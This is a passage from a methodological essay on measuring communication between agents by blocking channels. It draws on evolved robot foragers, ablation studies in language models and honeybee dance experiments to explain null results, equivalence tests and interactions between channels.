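The other columns rule this out. The robots signal in 97.1 per cent of steps on the food and 16.4 per cent of steps off it, so the signal carries information about food. Randomising the signal's direction lowers fitness by 0.062, so the receiver responds to where the signal comes from. The pair shows positive signalling and positive listening, but no dependence.

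One possible reason is that too many of the signals are false. If the robots spend 25.7 per cent of their time on the food, the share of signals that come from a robot on the food is

(0.971 × 0.257) / (0.971 × 0.257 + 0.164 × 0.743) ≈ 0.67.

A third of the signals therefore come from a robot that is somewhere else. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for the referential pair. Following a signal that is wrong a third of the time may waste as much search time as it saves.

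Another possible explanation is that the reflexes keep the receiver from benefiting even from a true signal. The avoidance reflex treats the partner as an obstacle, and both robots were on the food together only 4.9 per cent of the time. But avoidance preceded only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food, so Montes-Gonzalez thinks the larger problem was that reflexes took over about a third of all steps, mostly away from the food, and disrupted searching and approach. Reflexes alone don't seem to make a signal useless, because the first EASA evolved pair signals far more selectively and its signal improves performance by 3.7 seconds per robot (p = 1 × 10⁻⁴). However, evolution had also weakened that pair's avoidance reflex, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

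### Dependence is not advantage

The referential pair's fitness falls by 0.128 when its signal is off, but communication does not necessarily improve fitness by that much. The silent pair, which evolved in the same arena with the same kind of network, scores 0.574 without any communication. The referential pair scores only 0.014 more, a difference of less than a second per robot. None of the differences between the three pairs is statistically significant (p > 0.38 for each comparison).

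The definitions given earlier explain how both figures can be right. Subtracting advantage from dependence leaves

dependence − advantage = F(evolved without a usable channel) − F(evolved with the channel, channel blocked).

The two quantities are equal only if blocked robots do as well as robots that evolved to manage without the channel. Here the blocked referential pair does worse, scoring 0.460, which is 0.114 below the silent pair. Perhaps evolution selected less strongly for solitary search in a population where a partner's signal could often replace it.

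Montes-Gonzalez also ran evolution three times in an arena 1.5 metres across, with 90-second episodes. Again, one pair evolved a referential signal, one a beacon and one no signal. In the table below, the silent pair from the same arena represents robots without a usable channel.

| Pair | Normal | Off | Silent pair | Dependence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arena, referential | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.014 |
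| Small arena, beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.574 | 0.497 | 0.026 |
| Large arena, referential | 0.551 | 0.378 | 0.387 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Large arena, beacon | 0.229 | 0.082 | 0.387 | 0.147 | −0.158 |

The most striking case is the beacon pair in the large arena, which depends on its signal but does worse than the silent pair, which has no communication system. Blocking the signal lowers the beacon pair's fitness from 0.229 to 0.082, yet the silent pair spends about 14 seconds more per robot on the food (p = 0.0004). Montes-Gonzalez suggests that a beacon, which signals only the partner's position, can mislead the receiver when the food is hard to find.

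For the referential pair in the large arena, dependence and advantage are nearly equal because the blocked robots search about as well as the silent ones (0.378 against 0.387). The referential pair gains about 15 seconds per robot over the silent pair (p = 0.0003) and loses slightly more when its signal is blocked. An experimenter with only the blocking test could not have known that the two measures were so close.

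Each row of the table rests on one pair, but a larger study also found populations that depended on a signal without outperforming those that lacked it. *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, by Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, describes 20 populations evolved on a very similar task, in groups of 20 robots that could emit blue or green light. In all 20 populations, robots came to emit one colour on the food. In nine, they also emitted the other colour away from it, which marked places without food. Blocking this additional signal lowered performance in those nine populations in every generation after the first. Even with it, they averaged 0.168, against 0.196 for the 11 populations that used one colour. The researchers suggest that a population cannot easily leave the poorer system, because changing either the signal or the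 response alone breaks it. However, when robots from different populations competed for the same food, those with two signals did better, 0.14 against 0.111, so the advantage of a signal can depend on which other robots are present.

A silent pair is also an imperfect substitute for robots without a channel, because it had a channel throughout evolution and the experimenter selects it afterwards for not using it. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, made the proper comparison by disabling the robots' lights from the start of evolution. They evolved 20 populations with lights and 20 without for each of four combinations of relatedness within a colony and level of selection. Being able to signal improved colony performance in three of the combinations and lowered it in the fourth, where colony members were unrelated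 and selection favoured the best individuals. In that fourth combination, robots emitted light far from the food, and in 17 of 20 populations others still approached the light. The mechanism is deception among competitors rather than a poor beacon, but the advantage is negative in both cases.

Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*. In their simulation, a sender finds out which of five sites holds food and can then signal to a receiver in a shared nest. Forty populations evolved with a working signal, and 40 evolved with the receiver's signal input fixed at zero. Performance averaged 0.472 with the signal and stayed close to 0.2 without it. The researchers then altered the signals of the evolved agents. Performance did not change when the signal's strength followed the same pattern wherever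 the food was, but shifting when the signal began lowered performance in 38 of the 40 populations. The senders were communicating through the timing of their return to the nest.

Those agents clearly depended on timing. But when Bernard and colleagues evolved new populations whose senders had to move at a fixed speed in one direction, so that timing could no longer vary with the location of the food, the agents used the signal's strength instead and reached 0.510. Timing therefore had no advantage over signal strength. It had evolved first because senders already returned sooner from nearby food, and receivers could use this immediately. The fixed speed changed the senders' movements as well as their messages, so the comparison is imperfect, but with 40 populations on each side it is much stronger evidence than a single pair of robots.

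### What happened when the robots had a compass

Montes-Gonzalez also evolved robots that received the direction of the food as an input. They drove almost straight to it, both robots arrived in every test episode, and they spent 93 per cent of their time there. Some robots signalled early in evolution, but the population's signalling rate fell below 1.5 per cent by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. Blocking the champion's signal changed nothing, as expected, since the robots no longer signalled.

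The run with a compass probably ended in silence because a signal about the location of food is useless to a robot that already knows it, but the experiment supports this explanation less firmly than it may seem. Only one run had a compass, and two of the six runs without a compass or reflexes also ended in silence. If that proportion is typical, a single run would have about a one-in-three chance of ending in silence even if the compass made no difference to signalling. It is also unclear why the signalling rate fell all the way to zero. Signalling carries no penalty in this task, so a useless signal could have persisted at any rate by chance. Perhaps signals still distracted receivers that reacted to them, or perhaps the silent robots happened to steer better.

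Other work makes the interpretation more credible. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, found no detectable effect of a signal on the success of robots that could already sense the direction of the food. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, with 25 training runs per condition. In one task, two simulated humanoids carried an object by fixed handles. One did not know the target but could feel its partner's movements through the object. Neither a learned channel nor one that perfectly transmitted the hidden information improved success by more than 0.001 over no channel. In another task, an aerial observer had to guide a ground vehicle that it could not touch. The learned channel raised success from 0 to 98.3 per cent, although a simple scripted vehicle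 managed 24 per cent without messages.

Montes-Gonzalez changed only the compass, but did so in a single run. Chauhan and Bera have many runs, but their two tasks differ in much besides what one agent can feel of the other. Their humanoids also succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time without a channel, which left almost no room for improvement.

Montes-Gonzalez goes further in the abstract of the e-puck study and suggests that communication emerges in proportion to the value of the information it transmits. The results from the large arena count against this, because the referential signal's advantage over silence was more than ten times as large there as in the small arena, yet two runs out of three evolved a signal in both. The value of the information may determine whether a signal is useful, but not whether it evolves. A robot gains nothing by signalling if no partner responds, or by responding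 if no partner signals, so a population that starts out silent can easily stay silent.

### How far the result extends

Each main condition has three runs, and the compass, EASA safe and EASA eat conditions seem to have one each. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, suggests at least 10 independent runs as a practical minimum. Treating the 100 test episodes as independent runs would be what the guide calls pseudoreplication, so the very small p-values for the referential pair apply only to that pair.

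Three runs per group are enough to show the difference in performance here. The three champions controlled by the network alone averaged 0.587 and the three EASA evolved champions 0.362, while scores within each group varied by less than 0.03. The difference is still clear with the run as the unit of analysis (p = 0.0001). However, six runs are too few to estimate precisely how often each strategy evolves. Two of the six were silent, which is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of silent runs anywhere between 4 and 78 per cent, even assuming that the size of the arena has no influence.

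Estimates based on more runs than this can still change as runs are added. Chauhan and Bera tested how much a learning pair benefits from starting with agents already trained with a hand-designed signal. The estimated gain in success was 0.372 after 12 runs, 0.272 after 16 and 0.295 after 25.

The champions may also be unrepresentative of their populations, since Montes-Gonzalez selected them for high fitness and analysed only them. All the robots were simulated, and although he checked the simulated e-puck against an established model, he did not test the evolved controllers on physical robots. He ran everything on one machine because the simulated physics differs slightly between computers. The study covers one task, one form of network and one evolutionary algorithm.

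The beacon shows why it is risky to draw conclusions about a strategy from one example. Montes-Gonzalez also tested the small-arena champions in the large arena, without evolving them further. The referential pair lost 5 per cent of its fitness, the beacon pair 23 per cent and the silent pair 36 per cent. Applied to the scores in the small arena, these losses leave the beacon pair at about 0.46 and the silent pair at about 0.37. Among the pairs that evolved in the large arena, the beacon pair came last, so the order is different, although he describes it as the same. The two beacon pairs also respond differently to blocking. In the small arena, a random direction did less harm than silence (0.203 against 0.103), and in the large arena it did more (0.029 against 0.082). The two pairs signal at similar rates but are different controllers, and whether a beacon is better than silence seems to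 depend on which pair is tested.

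## Reading a null result

A null result means that blocking the channel made no detectable difference. Two pairs of e-pucks produced null results for different reasons. The silent pair sent no signals to block, while the robots in the EASA safe pair followed each other's signals but gained nothing from doing so. A null result has at least eight possible causes, and each needs its own check.

### A receiver that does not need the message

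The simplest explanation for a null result is that the agents don't use the channel. The sender's messages may never vary, which you can check by recording them. Or the receiver may ignore the messages, which Lazaridou and Baroni warn can happen no matter how informative they are. You can check for this with the test for positive listening.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, turned this check into a number. In their game one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They take turns to send one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Let z be the partner's next move, p(z | m) the probability of that move after the real message m, and q(z) its average probability over messages drawn at random. The effect of the message is

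Σ p(z | m) log [p(z | m) / q(z)],

which is zero if the message makes no difference. Messages from the agent with the fruit scored 5.0 on average. In agents that had only ever received one fixed dummy message, the score was 0.13. Agents that never used a channel can thus still react a little to an unfamiliar input, and the experimenter should compare the score with that of such agents, not with zero.

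A receiver may also respond to messages but have another source for the same information. The robots in Montes-Gonzalez's 3D simulation sense the direction of the food directly, so a signal from a partner at the food adds little information. Running the blocking test twice, once with the other source available and once with it masked, checks for this. If blocking the message lowers performance only when the other source is masked, the message duplicates that source. Two channels between agents can hide each other's contribution in the same way. The masked test can also produce a null result of its own, because robots without a direction sensor may do so badly that no signal can help them.

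### Compensation inside the receiver

A network can lose an important component and still produce nearly the same output, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a clear case in GPT-2-small, where three components help the model complete a sentence with the right name. Disabling all three lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup components made up for the loss. Disabling the three and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats such a mismatch between joint and separate effects as the sign of redundancy. In the models it covers, removing five components known for continuing repeated patterns did not eliminate the models' ability to do so, and removing other components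 grouped with them also did damage.

It is natural to suppose that a backup lies dormant until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is active all along. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in those neurons to a series of strengths λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about truth, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. The contribution of most downstream units to the right verdict followed a straight line:

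E(λ) = a + γλ.

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight: it opposes the main signal in the intact network, and its opposition weakens as the signal does. A dormant backup would instead stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In GPT-2-small's name task, seven of the ten components that the researchers could test were also counterweights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of dormant backups.

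A unit that normally counteracts another can look like a backup that compensates for its loss. Suppose one unit in a robot's controller responds to a message by adding 1.0 to the robot's tendency to turn towards its partner, and a second unit, which takes the first unit's output as input, subtracts 0.6. The net effect is 0.4. Disabling the first unit removes both contributions, so the tendency falls by only 0.4. The second unit has simply stopped subtracting, but it can look as if a backup had switched on and restored 0.6. If the experimenter holds the second unit at its usual −0.6 while disabling the first, the tendency falls by the full 1.0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes the same check. After removing the three main components, the researchers held the recovered backups at their normal outputs, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

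Compensation also seems to depend on what the network has lost. Kousar and Zia found compensation in an image classifier, and they used shuffled disturbances of equal size to show that it depended on the content of the missing component rather than the size of the disturbance.

If blocking a message lowers performance by 0.4, that fall correctly measures how much the behaviour depends on the message. But a small fall doesn't show that the message does little inside the receiver, because other units may compensate for its loss. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the receiver's internal activity with and without the message, then repeating the block while holding whatever changed at its original value. If the channel carries continuous numbers, weakening the message in steps will also show whether the other units respond gradually or only once the message is gone.

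### Scores that hide an effect

A message may change what the receiver does without changing the score. A pair of robots that already succeeds in 99 per cent of episodes can gain at most one percentage point from communication. Montes-Gonzalez's robots in the 2D simulation and Chauhan and Bera's humanoids both came close to the maximum score. A harder task or a shorter time limit lowers the score and leaves more room for improvement. In the 3D simulation, cutting the time limit from 6,000 to 2,000 physics steps lowered one robot's success from 52.7 to 15.7 per cent and the other's from 72.7 to 21.0 per cent.

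The score may also measure the wrong thing. If a signal brings the second robot to the food sooner, a score that counts only arrivals within the time limit will miss most of the benefit. The experimenter should also record something close to what the message could change, such as the time from first hearing it to arriving.

Another possibility is that the message matters only in rare situations. Suppose it raises success by 20 points, but only in the 5 per cent of episodes in which an obstacle blocks the usual path. Averaged over all episodes, its effect is one point. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. For a true difference d between two success rates near p, a test at the usual 5 per cent level has 80 per cent power with about

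n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

episodes per condition. With p at 0.5, detecting one point takes about 39,000 episodes, and detecting 20 points takes about 100. It is far cheaper to test only episodes with the obstacle. But the experimenter has to select them by something settled before any message arrives, such as the layout of the arena. Selecting them by later events would put different kinds of episode into the two conditions.

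Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel out, as they nearly do in the EASA safe pair and in one of Zhang and Emu's tests on language models. Separating the content effect from the presence effect can reveal this, as can running each episode with and without the message and counting how many improve and how many get worse. But a robot's path can change for trivial reasons, so the experimenter needs to know how many outcomes flip after a harmless change, such as a tiny shift in the starting position.

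Averaging across runs can also hide an effect. A random direction did less harm than silence to one of the e-puck beacon pairs and more to the other, so an average over the two would describe neither pair. Results for each run should come before any average. But testing every run separately will produce some false positives, on average two in 40 tests at the 5 per cent level if there is no real effect.

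The last cause of a null result is a sample that is too small. Montes-Gonzalez compared how often stalled robots got free when they heard a signal and when they didn't. With a limit of 4,000 steps, the difference was 7.6 points (1,020 observations with a signal, p < 0.0001). With a limit of 2,000 steps, the difference was again 7.6 points, but there were only 36 observations with a signal, and the result was not significant (p = 0.146). Reading the second result as "no effect" would be a mistake caused only by the small number of observations.

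### Five hundred episodes with and without a signal

These figures come from Montes-Gonzalez's study of a communication system in a 3D simulation with friction, collisions and inertia. He had first evolved the system in a flat, grid-based simulation without physics. He evolved the controllers of the two robots, A and B, separately, and continued evolving them for 150 generations in 3D before testing. An episode lasts 6,000 steps, or 25 seconds of simulated time, and each robot succeeds or fails on its own.

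A robot's signal input is

(θ / π) × e^(−d / 0.563),

where θ is the angle to its partner and d is the distance. The input is active only when the partner has reached the food and is signalling. It is zero at all other times, so every robot meets long stretches of zeros during evolution, and switching the signal off gives it nothing unfamiliar. (A partner straight ahead also produces a zero, which the robot cannot tell from silence.)

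| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with signal | 49.8% | 71.2% |
| Success without signal | 49.0% | 73.4% |
| Difference | +0.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −5.4 to +7.0 | −7.7 to +3.3 |
| 90% confidence interval | −4.4 to +6.0 | −6.9 to +2.5 |

The intervals assume 500 independent episodes in each condition. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is then

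√[p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500],

which is 3.2 points when both rates are near 50 per cent. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent interval, about 6 points either way. The data therefore fit a signal that raises A's success by 7 points as well as one that lowers it by 5. Had the true effect been 5 points, a test of this size would have detected it only about 35 per cent of the time.

Another of Montes-Gonzalez's results shows how much the success rate can vary by chance. In the 300 episodes he used to measure the effect of the time limit, robot A succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time at 6,000 steps, 2.9 points more than in the 500 episodes with the signal on. The controller and time limit were the same, so this difference was due to chance alone, and it was larger than the change from switching off the signal.

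Averaging over all episodes also dilutes the effect. A robot can hear a signal only after its partner has reached the food, so the first robot to arrive has never heard one. If success means reaching the food, B can benefit from the signal in at most about half of its episodes, because its partner reaches the food in only about half of them. A signal that raised B's success rate by 4 percentage points in the episodes where B heard it would therefore raise B's overall rate by at most about 2 points.

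### Showing that an effect is small

A p-value above 0.05 cannot show that an effect is absent, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a stated margin. Before seeing the data, the experimenter chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other, rather than zero. The experimenter rejects it only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90 per cent instead of 95 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each at the 5 per cent level.

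By this standard, the 3D results support equivalence within 7 points for both robots, but not within 5. Seven points would be an odd margin to choose in advance, since a signal that raised the success rate from 50 to 56 per cent would be well worth having.

If the true difference is zero, the number of episodes per condition needed for 80 per cent power is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ².

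The figure 1.645 belongs to a one-sided test at 5 per cent. The other, 1.282, leaves a 10 per cent chance of failing at each end of the interval, 20 per cent in all. With p at 0.5:

| Margin | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 |
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 10,700 |
| 1 point | 42,800 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many episodes. With enough episodes, a difference can be both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero. For example, with 40,000 episodes per condition, an observed difference of one point would have a 90 per cent interval from about 0.4 to 1.6, which excludes zero but lies within a margin of 2 points.

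Using the same episodes in both conditions reduces the cost here too. When each episode simply succeeds or fails, only those whose outcome changes contribute to the uncertainty. Let b be the share of episodes that succeed only with the signal, and c the share that succeed only without it. The estimated effect is b − c, and its variance over n pairs is

[b + c − (b − c)²] / n.

If the outcome differs in 10 per cent of pairs, equally often in each direction, showing equivalence within 2 percentage points takes about 2,100 pairs, compared with 10,700 episodes per condition without pairing. If it differs in half of the pairs, pairing doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed.

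The 3D simulation suits this design. With the same starting positions and random numbers, the two versions of an episode should be identical until one robot reaches the food and signals, so the outcome for that robot cannot differ. Each robot has its own random number generator, so a change in one robot's behaviour does not affect the other's random numbers. After the first signal, collisions may quickly make the two versions diverge, and a pilot run would show how often their outcomes differ.

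Even 10,700 episodes would settle the matter only for this one evolved pair.

### Why the stall figures are not a blocking test

Montes-Gonzalez also looked at stalls, in which a robot tries to move but stays where it is. In 150 further episodes of 6,000 steps, stalled robots got free at 12.2 per cent of decision points when they heard a signal and at 1.5 per cent when they didn't. He concludes that the signal helps robots out of stalls and does not guide them to their partner. That may be true, but nobody switched the signal off in this comparison, which is only between moments when robots happened to hear a signal and moments when they didn't.

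Those moments differ in other ways. A signal occurs only after the partner has reached the food, which means later in the episode, with the partner off the route and perhaps in an easier arena. Suppose there are two kinds of stall. A robot brushing against an obstacle gets free at 20 per cent of decision points, and a robot wedged in a corner at 1 per cent, and the signal affects neither. If 59 per cent of the decision points with a signal involve brushing, but only 2.6 per cent of those without, the rates come out as

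0.59 × 20% + 0.41 × 1% ≈ 12.2%

0.026 × 20% + 0.974 × 1% ≈ 1.5%.

The mixture reproduces both observed figures even though the signal has no effect. The proportions are invented, but a robot that stays stuck does contribute many more decision points than one that frees itself immediately, which gives long stalls a large weight in the count.

The decision points are not independent either. The 2,054 points with a signal come from at most 150 episodes, an average of at least 13.7 per episode. If m points from the same episode have outcomes that correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

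1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 4.8, and the difference falls from 14.8 standard errors to about 6.7. The difference would still be significant, so the mixture of stalls is the bigger concern.

Fixed rules also produced much of the behaviour. Once a robot reaches the food, a rule makes it signal at 90 per cent of decision points, whatever its network selects. When a robot stalls, another rule sometimes replaces its choice with "signal/explore", which turns both wheels forwards. The chance of this starts at 20 per cent and rises to as much as 95 per cent in a long stall. Some escapes may therefore result from this rule rather than from the network's response to a signal. The fitness score also rewarded robots for approaching a signalling partner, so even a real response to the signal would not have emerged unprompted.

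Stalls are much more common in 3D than in 2D and lower the success rate there, so if the signal made escape eight times as likely, more robots should reach the food with it than without it. Success rates are no higher with the signal, although signals may come too late in the 25 seconds to change the outcome. A proper test would save the simulation's state whenever a robot stalls while its partner is signalling. It would then continue from that state twice, once with the signal and once without, and record how soon the robot gets free and whether it reaches the food.

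### Routes around the block

A null result can also occur because the information travels by a route the block leaves open. The foragers that Bernard and colleagues evolved performed no worse when the signal's strength stopped varying with the food's location, because they communicated through timing. An experimenter who blocked only signal strength would have reported that the agents did not communicate.

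The receiver can hear the sender only when both are in the nest, so it could use both when the signal began and how long it lasted. The researchers blocked the use of duration by forcing senders to stay in the nest once they had entered it, so that the signal's length no longer varied normally. This significantly lowered performance in 21 of the 40 populations. Shifting the signal's onset lowered performance in 20 of those 21 and in 18 others. In the one remaining population, neither change significantly lowered performance.

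To block all the routes at once, the experimenter has to replace the receiver's whole input over time, including when the signal starts and stops. A complete recording from a trial with the food elsewhere would do this, but averaging a single property of the signal would not.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents learned to share information without using messages. When the researchers replaced every message with a fixed symbol during training, agents without memory picked the better tool in 84.8 per cent of games. This is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, because some tools are better for most fruits. Agents with memory reached 88.5 per cent. When the researchers inspected these agents' games, they found, for example, that the agent with the tools had learned to pass its turn if the first tool had a round end. Its partner, which could see the fruit, used that to decide whether to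 pick a tool or pass in turn.

Agents need memory to use this code. Without it, an agent that always receives the same symbol cannot tell the first turn of the game from the third, so it cannot know whether its partner has already passed. Games without real messages lasted 1.5 turns on average when agents had memory, compared with 0.5 when they did not.

The extra route makes the messages look less valuable. Restoring them raised success by 12.1 points in agents without memory and by 8.9 points in agents with it. In a game with more turns or fewer things to convey, agents might have conveyed everything by passing, and blocking the messages would not have changed their success rate. To check for such a route, the experimenter can try to predict what the sender saw from everything the receiver can observe: timing, the sender's position, the number of turns and how the episode ends. If any of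 these predicts it better than chance while the messages are blocked, information can still get through.

### Honeybees with disoriented dances

Biologists have faced most of these problems in experiments on honeybees. A forager that has found food dances on the vertical comb in the dark hive, and the angle between her run and the vertical gives the angle between the food and the sun. If experimenters turn the hive on its side, the comb no longer has an upward direction, and the bee still dances but her runs point in all directions. A directional light, which bees treat as the sun, restores the information. As *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use* explains, experimenters can therefore keep every hive on its side and vary only the light, so the tilt does not confound the comparison.

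The block removes direction from the dance, but other bees can still learn that there is food and what it smells like. Without a check that the block works, a null result may only mean that it failed. The supplement to *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity* reports how consistently the runs in a dance pointed the same way, which differed significantly between upright combs, horizontal combs with light and horizontal combs in the dark.

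Sherman and Visscher used this method in California for *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing*, swapping the treatments between colonies at intervals. Colonies with oriented dances collected more food overall, but Innovations Report's *UC Riverside entomologists report bee-dancing brings more food to honeybee colonies* adds that the effect was strong only in winter. Later experiments gave equally mixed results:

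| Setting | What happened when dances lost their direction |
|---|---|
| California, winter | Colonies collected much less food |
| California, summer | Weak difference |
| California, autumn | No difference |
| India, tropical habitat | Fewer days with weight gains |
| Central European and Mediterranean habitats | No clear loss |
| Five desert habitats and seasons | Loss in one of the five |
| Landscapes of varying heterogeneity | Nectar intake about the same, pollen down by 40 per cent |
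| Temperate landscape altered by people | Colonies collected more food |

*Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs* cites Dornhaus and Chittka's comparison between India and Europe, and Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus's desert experiments, as evidence that the benefit depends on how food is distributed in space and time. Slides from Chittka Lab explain that foraging sites are much more clumped in the tropical forest, and that without directions the Indian colonies lost their days of high nectar intake. A short test that missed those days could have found no benefit.

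The bees can also find food by smell. In Sherman and Visscher's work, about a quarter of the recruits that reached a feeder 250 metres away had only the odour to guide them. The share of recruits from hives with oriented dances grew with distance, so a test with all the food near the hive would have understated the value of directions. An experimenter who weighed only nectar would also have missed the loss in pollen.

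In *Honeybees forage more successfully without the "dance language" in challenging environments* (2019), Robbie I'Anson Price, Christoph Grüter and colleagues found that colonies with disoriented dances did better. These colonies produced 29 per cent more honey over 18 days, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Honeybees' waggle dance no longer useful in some cultivated landscapes* (2019). The researchers think the bees saved time by going out to search instead of waiting for dances. Directions help a bee find food, but waiting for them takes time, so the net effect of the dances can be positive, negative or close to zero.

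The test lasted 18 days because foragers remember good sites for several days and could have kept visiting them after the block began. Foragers typically live about 18 days once they start leaving the hive, so a block of that length outlasts most of these memories. An agent with memory raises the same problem, since it can still use the messages it received before its channel was blocked halfway through an episode. But a long block also gives bees time to adapt. They gradually lost interest in the disoriented dances, so the result reflects what colonies can do after adjusting to the loss, as with the mice whose visual cortex was silenced for whole sessions.

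### What may be written after a null result

The conclusions a null result supports depend on the accompanying evidence. A null result alone is not enough to conclude that agents do not communicate or that a channel has no function. Any of the statements below should also specify the replacement message, the score, the number of independent runs and the confidence interval.

| Evidence | What may be written |
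|---|---|
| Only a p-value above 0.05 | "We detected no effect. The data are compatible with effects between these two values." |
| A 90 per cent interval inside a margin chosen in advance | "Blocking this channel changed this score by less than the margin." |
| Messages that never vary | "The sender transmitted no information in the content of its messages." |
| No change in the receiver's actions under any message the sender emits | "The receiver did not respond to messages in the situations tested." |
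| A loss that appears only with another source masked | "The receiver can use the message, but normally has the same information from elsewhere." |
| A response to messages, with a score near its maximum | "The receiver responds, but this task cannot show whether that helps." |
| Gains in some episodes or runs and losses in others, beyond what harmless changes produce | "The average effect is near zero, but the message has effects that cancel." |
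| A block on one property of the signal | "Performance did not detectably depend on this property. We did not test timing, movement or other routes." |
| A single evolved pair | "This pair did not detectably depend on the channel", with no claim about what evolution usually produces |

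## Testing several channels, including one the sender hears itself

Agents often have more than one channel, and blocking the channels one at a time can be very misleading about what they do together. In the earlier example with food behind one of two doors, suppose the sender has both a lamp and a buzzer. In one pair of robots, the lamp and the buzzer each indicate the correct door, so the receiver needs only one of them. In another pair, the lamp indicates a door and the buzzer indicates whether to take that door or the other one. Both cases are equally common, so neither channel is useful alone. In a third pair, the lamp indicates the correct door in half of the episodes and the buzzer does so in the other half.

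| | Either is enough | Both needed | Separate contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both channels open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success, lamp blocked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Success, buzzer blocked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Success, both blocked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loss with both blocked | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Communication is worth 0.4 to every pair. An experimenter who blocks one channel at a time finds nothing in the first pair, and in the second finds the same 0.4 twice. The error equals a quantity called the interaction:

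I = F(both) − F(lamp only) − F(buzzer only) + F(neither).

I equals the sum of the two single losses minus the joint loss. It is −0.4 for the first pair, whose channels are redundant; +0.4 for the second, whose channels work only together; and zero for the third. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) defines an interaction between genes or neurons that reduces to this formula when there are only two.

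Signals that travel in opposite directions can also interact. In *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, Marocco and Nolfi (2006) evolved teams of four simulated robots to divide themselves evenly between two target areas. A robot alone in an area emits a signal that attracts others, and a robot that approaches in response almost stops signalling. When the researchers tested two robots with a single area, using the simpler of their two designs, both robots reached it in 80.9 per cent of trials under normal conditions and in 53.2 per cent when neither could hear the other. The figure fell to 22.5 per cent, in what appears to be the same test, when the robots could hear each other but the approaching robot could not go quiet. The approaching robot's unwanted signal therefore reduced performance more than blocking all signals did, probably because a robot inside an area changes its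 own signal when it hears another robot, which disrupts the signal the approaching robot is following.

### Every combination, or a sample of them

A full factorial design tests every combination of open and blocked channels, so n channels need 2ⁿ conditions. Two channels need four: both open, only the first blocked, only the second blocked, and both blocked. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) computes all 16 combinations of the four factors it has to separate when comparing a network of AI agents with human networks. But five robots that can each signal separately to every other robot have 20 channels. At five minutes per condition, the time Montes-Gonzalez's simulations take, a full factorial test of 20 channels would last about ten years.

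The remedy is to test a sample of the combinations and predict the rest. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, worked this out for neurons, but the same method serves for channels. Their algorithm gives each neuron i a contribution cᵢ, adds up the contributions of the neurons left intact, and converts the sum into a predicted performance:

predicted performance = f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + mₙcₙ),

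where mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if the experimenter has disabled it. The function f can have any shape as long as it never falls. The algorithm starts from arbitrary contributions, fits f to the measured performances, adjusts the contributions to suit the new f, and repeats until the error stops shrinking. The shape of f takes care of many interactions. In the example with the doors, the lamp and the buzzer would each get a contribution of 0.5. For the redundant pair f would already reach 0.9 at a sum of 0.5, and for the pair that needs both channels it would reach 0.9 only at 1.

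The researchers tried this on a ten-neuron network that they had designed to be difficult to analyze. Three of its neurons were involved in redundant connections, and disabling neurons one at a time failed to reveal their importance. Another neuron's activity correlated with performance but did not affect it. The algorithm recovered the importance of all ten neurons from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of intact and disabled neurons. It then predicted performance under 230 test combinations, with a correlation of 0.9978 between predicted and actual values. The 64 combinations were not sampled evenly, since each disabled either a few neurons or nearly all of them. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues expect systems with more redundancy to need larger samples, but experimenters seldom know in advance how much redundancy a system has.

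### Callers that need to hear themselves

Nunley ran a full factorial test on agents that each hear their partner's calls and their own. These two channels are easy to mistake for one.

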